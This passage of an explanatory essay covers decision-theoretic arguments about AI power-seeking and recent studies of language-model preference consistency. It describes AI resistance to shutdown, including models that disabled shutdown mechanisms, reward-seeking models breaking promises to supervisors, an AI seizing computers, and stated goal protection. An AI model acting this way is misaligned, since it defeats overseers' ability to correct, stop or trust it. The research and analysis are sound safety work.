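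The second row is more striking because it applies to every agent that has a goal. Such an agent would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach the stronger position. Staying alive can fit this pattern, since a surviving agent can usually get the outcome its destruction would have led to by doing nothing, and can also bring about many others. Money, energy and computing power come close to fitting it if they help with every goal, which Tarsney calls an idealisation.

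He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can support reliable predictions about agents with unknown goals. Suppose there are three outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. In a second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each.

| Utilities of the three outcomes | Rule one out | Raise one |
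|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent wants the power to avoid disaster if it is easy to please, or to secure its favourite outcome if it is hard to please. An observer who doesn't know how easy the agent is to please can't predict its choice.

Tarsney thinks most real choices involve trade-offs like this, so his results are most informative about agents that could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. They are less informative about a world where many agents keep each other in check and seeking power is risky.

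These results aren't enough to support the coherence argument, because Tarsney assumes that the agent is a maximiser and doubts that the threat of losses is a good reason to expect an agent to be one. The results also don't show that real AI systems have random goals, and developers might succeed in giving an AI an aversion to power.

### Power when the list of outcomes is incomplete

Tarsney's agent knows every possible outcome. An agent that expects surprises might have more reason to seek power, because it needs to prepare for things it can't describe. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick from it later. Someone who values flexibility considers a set at least as good as any part of it, and may strictly prefer two sets combined to either alone.

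Uncertainty about future tastes can explain this. Suppose a traveller thinks they are equally likely, next month, to value Cardiff at 10 and Bangkok at 4 or the reverse. A ticket that fixes the city now is worth 7 today, while a ticket that leaves the choice open is worth 10. A traveller who already knew which city they would prefer would pay nothing extra for the open ticket.

The garage system also has a reason to keep its options open if it suspects that it will discover new distinctions and doesn't know how it will score them. Piermont showed that an agent that knows it is unaware of some possibilities may refuse to commit even to a detailed contingent plan. General resources seem ideal for such an agent, because it can use them for purposes it hasn't thought of yet.

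But to reason this way, the agent has to put a value on the unknown. Suppose a reserve of computing power costs 1, and the agent gives a 10 per cent chance to an emergency it can't describe. If the reserve would save it 20 in an emergency, the reserve is worth 2 on average and the agent should buy it. If it would save only 5, it is worth 0.5 and the agent shouldn't. An agent whose evidence allows any figure from 5 to 20 may not rank buying against not buying. An agent that uses Hammond's subjective evaluations will pick one figure, and its interest in resources will depend on that figure.

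Gathering resources can also close off options. An AI that seizes computers might alarm people who previously trusted it, and it can't win back their trust just by leaving the computers idle. In that case, the AI has lost some of the options it had before it seized the computers, so Tarsney's first two results don't apply. An agent that is unaware of some consequences can't be sure whether those results apply.

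A cautious agent doesn't always hold back. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that something unforeseen happens. If nothing does, seizing the computers is worth 5 and leaving them alone is worth 0. An agent that judges by the worst case might fear that seizing them would provoke a reaction worth −40. Seizing is then worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 40 = −4, so the agent leaves the computers alone. But it might also fear that staying weak would expose it to an unknown threat worth −60. Leaving the computers alone is then worth 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 60 = −12, so the cautious choice is to seize them.

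Unawareness can also affect how far ahead an agent plans. Dekel and colleagues gave a reason for preferring short contracts, and an AI that kept its plans short for the same reason would have less time to benefit from resources it gathered now.

Competition could push in the other direction. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* discusses "commitment races", in which agents gain an advantage by binding themselves to a policy before their rivals do. If two drivers are heading for a narrow bridge and one visibly locks the steering wheel, the other has to give way. An early AI might likewise rush to bind itself before it understood its situation, and use a method that handled later discoveries badly.

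An agent that doesn't suspect its list of outcomes is incomplete has none of these doubts, because it treats its decision tree as the whole problem, like the sailors who had never heard of the Sirens. If more computers would make every outcome on its list easier to bring about, it will want more computers. So unawareness weakens the case for predicting that an AI will seek power, but mainly when the AI knows that it may be missing something.

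### Dangerous without being a maximiser

Tarsney's strongest result doesn't depend on complete preferences. Suppose John and David are sharing a pizza. They agree that pepperoni is better than mushroom, but can't agree on how anchovy compares with either. A weak position gives them a one-in-three chance of each topping. A stronger position offers that lottery and every small variation on it, including one that makes pepperoni slightly more likely and mushroom slightly less. Both prefer that variation, so they have a reason to want the stronger position despite their disagreement about anchovy.

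The same reasoning applies to any agent that prefers at least one outcome to another, however many others it leaves unranked. Gaps in an AI's preferences therefore do little to stop it from seeking power if it can see that a position gives it more control over everything. Doubt about whether the position gives it that control makes more difference.

Thornley, who rejects step 1, also holds that an AI need not be a maximiser to be dangerous. Grace makes a similar point with a range of imaginary thermostats. The simplest switches the heating on and off. A more capable one also opens and closes the windows. The most extreme keeps a room at 68 degrees by buying research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. Humans are some way short of that, but Grace considers them close enough to maximisers to be alarming.

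Grace also doubts that the market will favour the most strongly goal-directed systems. Customers want a system that gets things done, but not if its side effects harm them more than its work helps them. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. But customers don't bear all the side effects, so Grace expects them to buy systems that pursue goals more forcefully than is good for everyone else.

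## How consistent present AI systems are

The coherence argument is about future AI, but researchers have begun to measure how consistent existing systems are. Most tests use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When a recent model has to choose between two outcomes, a single ranking of outcomes predicts most of its choices. Researchers disagree about why the other choices don't fit the ranking, and all of these choices are only weak evidence of how a model behaves when carrying out a task.

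### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". In most experiments the researchers asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options to cancel out any bias towards one letter.

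They then looked for the scores that best predicted the answers. Models often answer the same question differently, so each outcome has an average score μ and a variance σ², which measures how much its score fluctuates. The predicted probability that a model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1/2, the model should pick x 84 per cent of the time.

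These scores fitted the more capable models better. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all trios of outcomes would form a cycle, but fewer than 1 per cent did in the largest models. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average score of its possible outcomes.

The fit was looser when the models could answer freely. On questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option a little over 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences, which fits Omohundro's prediction that AI will protect its goals. But this was only a stated preference, and Mazeika and colleagues don't take it as evidence that present models actively resist such changes.

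Newer models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, and used the rankings to predict choices not used in the fitting. On average, 94 per cent of the predictions were right, and 89 per cent were right in the worst case. But the paper reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour, and the coherence argument is about behaviour.

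Offering only two options at a time can also hide inconsistencies. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found very few preference cycles, with a transitivity index ranging from 0.957 for a small model, Qwen 3 8B, to 1 for OpenAI's frontier models. But the models violated a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the odds of picking Cardiff over Bangkok don't depend on whether Amsterdam is also available. In a large world, where new options keep appearing, a system that violates this condition might change its choice between two old options even if it had learned nothing new about either.

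### One noisy ranking or several?

Mazeika and colleagues attribute changes in a model's answers to random fluctuations around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) disputes this, using a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. Every model in the study violated this condition on every set of questions, more often than chance would explain. The paper argues that a mixture of several rankings predicts the answers better than a single ranking does.

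This rules out a single ranking in which all scores fluctuate in the same way, but it doesn't by itself rule out the model Mazeika and colleagues used, in which some scores fluctuate more than others. Suppose A, B and C have average scores of 2, 1 and 0, A and B each have a variance of 0.1, and C has a variance of 8. A then beats B 99 per cent of the time but beats C only 76 per cent of the time, because C's score sometimes rises above A's. That violates the condition, although A, B and C still have a single ranking by average score.

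Their model does rule out cycles in majority choices, because the option with the higher average always wins more than half the time. The newest test, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026), gave models 12 sets of moral dilemmas, which varied in severity and in the order of presentation. It checked whether one ranking of moral principles could explain which principle a model favoured in each pair. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, with a consistent ranking in 10 of the 12 sets.

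The same study tested whether models draw at random from several consistent rankings, and no model fitted that description in most of its sets. So the evidence against a single ranking is fairly good, but researchers don't agree on what should replace it. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.2, and they may be more consistent.

Models also give inconsistent answers to questions about amounts. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a particular person would pay for various things. If the person would pay $10 for a mug and $7 for a pen, they should be indifferent between keeping the mug and swapping it for the pen plus $3. The models' answers didn't fit together in this way, and no single utility function could reproduce them. These were judgements about somebody else's preferences, but AI assistants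 increasingly act on such judgements.

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that some inconsistency is unavoidable. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for "Is A true?", 0.4 for "Is B true?" and 0.8 for "Is A or B true?". These probabilities are consistent if A and B can't both be true. But if the model always outputs its most likely answer, it will answer no, no and yes, which is a contradiction. Goldstein extends this reasoning to choices and concludes that money pumps can exploit language models.

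The argument applies mainly to answers from separate conversations. Within one conversation, the model can take its earlier answers into account because it processes them along with each new question. A record of refused offers, as in Thornley's original rule, could provide some of the same protection across conversations.

### Systematic and random mistakes

A system with a consistent goal should also make consistent mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task at least 30 times and splitting their errors into two parts:

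error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Hägele and colleagues measured the share of the error due to variance. This share can rise even as a model improves. For example, if bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.04 and variance from 0.10 to 0.06, the total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10, but variance's share rises from 25 to 60 per cent.

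The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI risk. In every setting, the errors were more random on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same science question. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer attempts were more random, so the pattern isn't due only to hard tasks taking longer.

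The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models had a smaller share of random errors on easy questions, but the same or a larger share on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias (systematic error) fell faster than variance (random error), which means they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

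Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. But their tasks had clear right answers, and they warn that bias could dominate where developers reward the wrong thing. Averaging several answers to a question also reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, though a system acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

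The results also don't show that the models' preferences violate any axiom. An agent with a consistent goal will make random mistakes if its reasoning is unreliable. An agent that picks at random between options it can't rank will make different choices from one attempt to the next, even if it never follows a dominated strategy.

### Indifferent or unranked?

Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign that a model's preferences are becoming complete. But a question that allows only "A" or "B" can't distinguish indifference from an unranked pair. On close calls, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome had that letter, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging over both orders turns either habit into a 50–50 split, and it made the fitted scores more accurate. Mazeika and colleagues infer that the models were expressing indifference, but an unranked pair could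 produce the same split.

Models may not say that a set of preferences leaves a question unsettled, even when they are allowed to. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a set of preferences that left some bundles of goods unranked, and asked which bundle ranked higher. The two models in this test answered correctly every time the preferences settled the question, but when the preferences didn't settle it, the models almost never said so.

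A small-improvement test would work better. A researcher would first find two outcomes that a model picks equally often, such as the egg and the album, and check that adding a dollar to either one makes the model reliably pick it over the original. The researcher would then compare each improved outcome with the other original. The table shows the results to expect if adding a dollar makes the model pick the improved version over the original 98 per cent of the time.

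| Choice | Share choosing the first option if indifferent | Share choosing the first option if unranked |
|---|---|---|
| Egg or album | 50% | 50% |
| Egg plus a dollar, or egg | 98% | 98% |
| Album plus a dollar, or album | 98% | 98% |
| Egg plus a dollar, or album | 98% | About 50% |
| Album plus a dollar, or egg | 98% | About 50% |

The middle column assumes that the egg's and the album's scores fluctuate equally. If they don't, one of the last two figures could be lower. But under Mazeika and colleagues' formula, the other would be at least 98 per cent, provided the dollar doesn't change how much a score fluctuates. If both stayed near 50 per cent, their model would be wrong.

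A model could still produce that result by adopting a different complete ranking each time someone asked. Someone testing the coherence argument would therefore also need to offer the model a series of trades. After swapping the egg for the album, a model that adopted a new ranking might accept the egg minus a dollar, whereas one that followed Thornley's rule would refuse. None of the studies above included either test, so they don't establish that language models have complete preferences.

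### How training could favour general goals

Besides the threat of exploitation, training could also make AI systems more consistent. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning. A grader, often a program, scores the system's attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more common.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form,

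change in a trait's frequency = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is 1 for attempts that show the trait and 0 for the rest, w is the weight that training gives an attempt, w̄ is the average weight, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far w and z rise and fall together.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts and five succeed. In four of the successes and one of the failures, the model began by working out what the grader would reward. If training gives successes twice the weight of failures, the covariance between this trait and the weight is 0.15, and the average weight is 1.5. Dividing the first by the second gives the increase in the trait's frequency, which is 0.1, from 50 to 60 per cent. A trait can spread in this way whether it causes success or merely accompanies it. A simulation in the paper confirmed this, as traits that had no effect on reward still spread if they were correlated with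 something that did. A trait that appeared in no attempt could not spread.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and others, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. More varied training may be one such pressure. The essay *Physics of RL* proposes, based on a toy mathematical model, that it makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

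As a simplified example, suppose a system makes 10,000 successful attempts during training. In 98 per cent of them it uses a habit that works only in the current environment, and in 2 per cent it works out what the grader rewards and does that. With one environment, training reinforces the habit 9,800 times and reward-seeking 200 times. With 1,000 environments, each habit gets about 10 reinforcements, but reward-seeking still gets 200 because it is the same strategy in every environment. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is varied enough.

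This argument doesn't need a coherence theorem. The pressure exists even if nobody tries to exploit the system, and it doesn't require the system to rank every pair of options. The pressure also favours a particular goal, whereas the theorems don't specify what an agent values.

Real models show some evidence of this pressure. A model that seeks reward and one that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, each on a different set. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed this. Each copy was then given coding tasks that it could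 finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Believed that the grader rewards finishing | Believed that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. These were intermediate versions from a run without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and some models recognised such set-ups as tests.

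Still, this is better evidence of goal pursuit than a good fit between answers and a utility function, because any record of behaviour fits some utility function. Højmark and colleagues changed the model's belief about what earns reward, and its behaviour changed in response, which wouldn't happen if the model were only following fixed habits.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, take another approach to the problem that any behaviour maximises something. They start with the probability of getting a given policy by choosing a reward function at random and finding a nearly optimal policy for it. They then divide this by the probability of getting the same policy by choosing a policy at random. In toy environments with ten states, policies that scored highly on this measure tended to reach more states and were less likely to stay where they were.

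A reward-seeking system's goal may not cover every situation. Højmark and colleagues point out that when no grader is present, the approval the system was pursuing is undefined. As with the garage-clearing system that discovered landfill, nothing in its old goal then determines what it should do next.

### Training agents to leave options unranked

Thornley hopes to make AI safer by training agents to prefer one course of events to another only if both last equally long. Such an agent would try to do its task well however long it ran, but it would have no preference for running longer, so it would lack that reason to resist being switched off. Thornley and four co-authors proposed a training method in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, and Carissa Cullen and colleagues have since applied the approach to agents that use neural networks.

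The method reduces the reward for any length of run that the agent keeps repeating. Suppose an agent collects coins in a small grid and can press a button to delay the end of the run. If each short run cuts the reward for later short runs by 10 per cent, a fourth short run earns 0.9³, or 73 per cent, of the full reward. The agent therefore learns to mix short and long runs, while still collecting as many coins as it can in each.

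According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Cullen and colleagues scored their agents on "Neutrality", how evenly the agents mix the available lengths, and "Usefulness", how well they do the task. The agents came close to the best possible score on both.

Agents like these could pass a small-improvement test. Suppose one chooses a short run with two coins and a long run with three equally often, and still does so when the short run offers a third coin. If it also always takes three coins over two within a short run, no utility function over single runs fits its choices. But even this pattern doesn't prove that its preferences are incomplete, because an agent that maximizes reward over a whole series of runs would also mix lengths.

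It also does not settle Wentworth's worry that such an agent might still stop people from pressing the button. In a small grid, training can cover every way of prolonging a run. A more capable system might find one that never came up in training, such as persuading someone to leave it on. Behaviour in the grid is weak evidence of what a system would do in that case.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, but its argument is about people's preferences. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, without letting them say that they can't rank the two. Someone who has to pick anyway may pick differently the next time. A system that assumes people have complete preferences will treat this as irrational, which can give it less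 reason to let people overrule it.

Benavoli and colleagues propose that an agent give absolute priority to the instruction to shut down. The agent first compares its options by whether they obey the instruction, and considers its task only when choosing between equally obedient options. This gives up continuity instead of completeness, because no amount of success at the task can make up for even a tiny risk of disobedience. They cite tests in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Their solution still depends on the agent recognising that an action evades shutdown, which is harder when the action is of a new kind.

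### Options the system has not met before

None of these studies tests how a system responds to an option or outcome that it has no concept of. Mazeika and colleagues put their questions in the middle of long software-engineering logs and found that the models' scores barely changed. But the logs were unrelated to the outcomes, so they gave the models no new possibilities to consider.

The nearest work is theoretical. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how far a system's past behaviour determines what it will do in a new environment. They assume that the system maximises a known utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the old environment.

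In one of their examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. It must then treat patients who take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure at a healthy level. Two models of the disease fit everything the AI has observed, but they imply different success rates for the new patients.

| Patients | Success with treatment A | Success with treatment B | Better choice |
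|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier patients, under either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| New patients, under the first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| New patients, under the second model | 80% | 40% | A |

An observer couldn't tell which treatment the AI would choose for the new patients, no matter how many earlier patients they had watched it treat. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. This is generally easier if the new conditions were already common in the old environment.

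Unawareness would make prediction even harder. In this example, the AI had considered the treatments and blood pressure from the start, and the observer knew what the AI was maximising. If a treatment turned out to have a side effect the AI had never considered, the observer would also need to know how the AI would score that side effect.

Researchers could test this on language models with a version of the garage example. They could ask a model to choose between invented services whose results are described only as "done" or "not done". They could then reveal that "done" covers two different cases and repeat the questions to see which of its old rankings the model kept. Running the test on many models would show whether more capable ones extend their old preferences in the same way.
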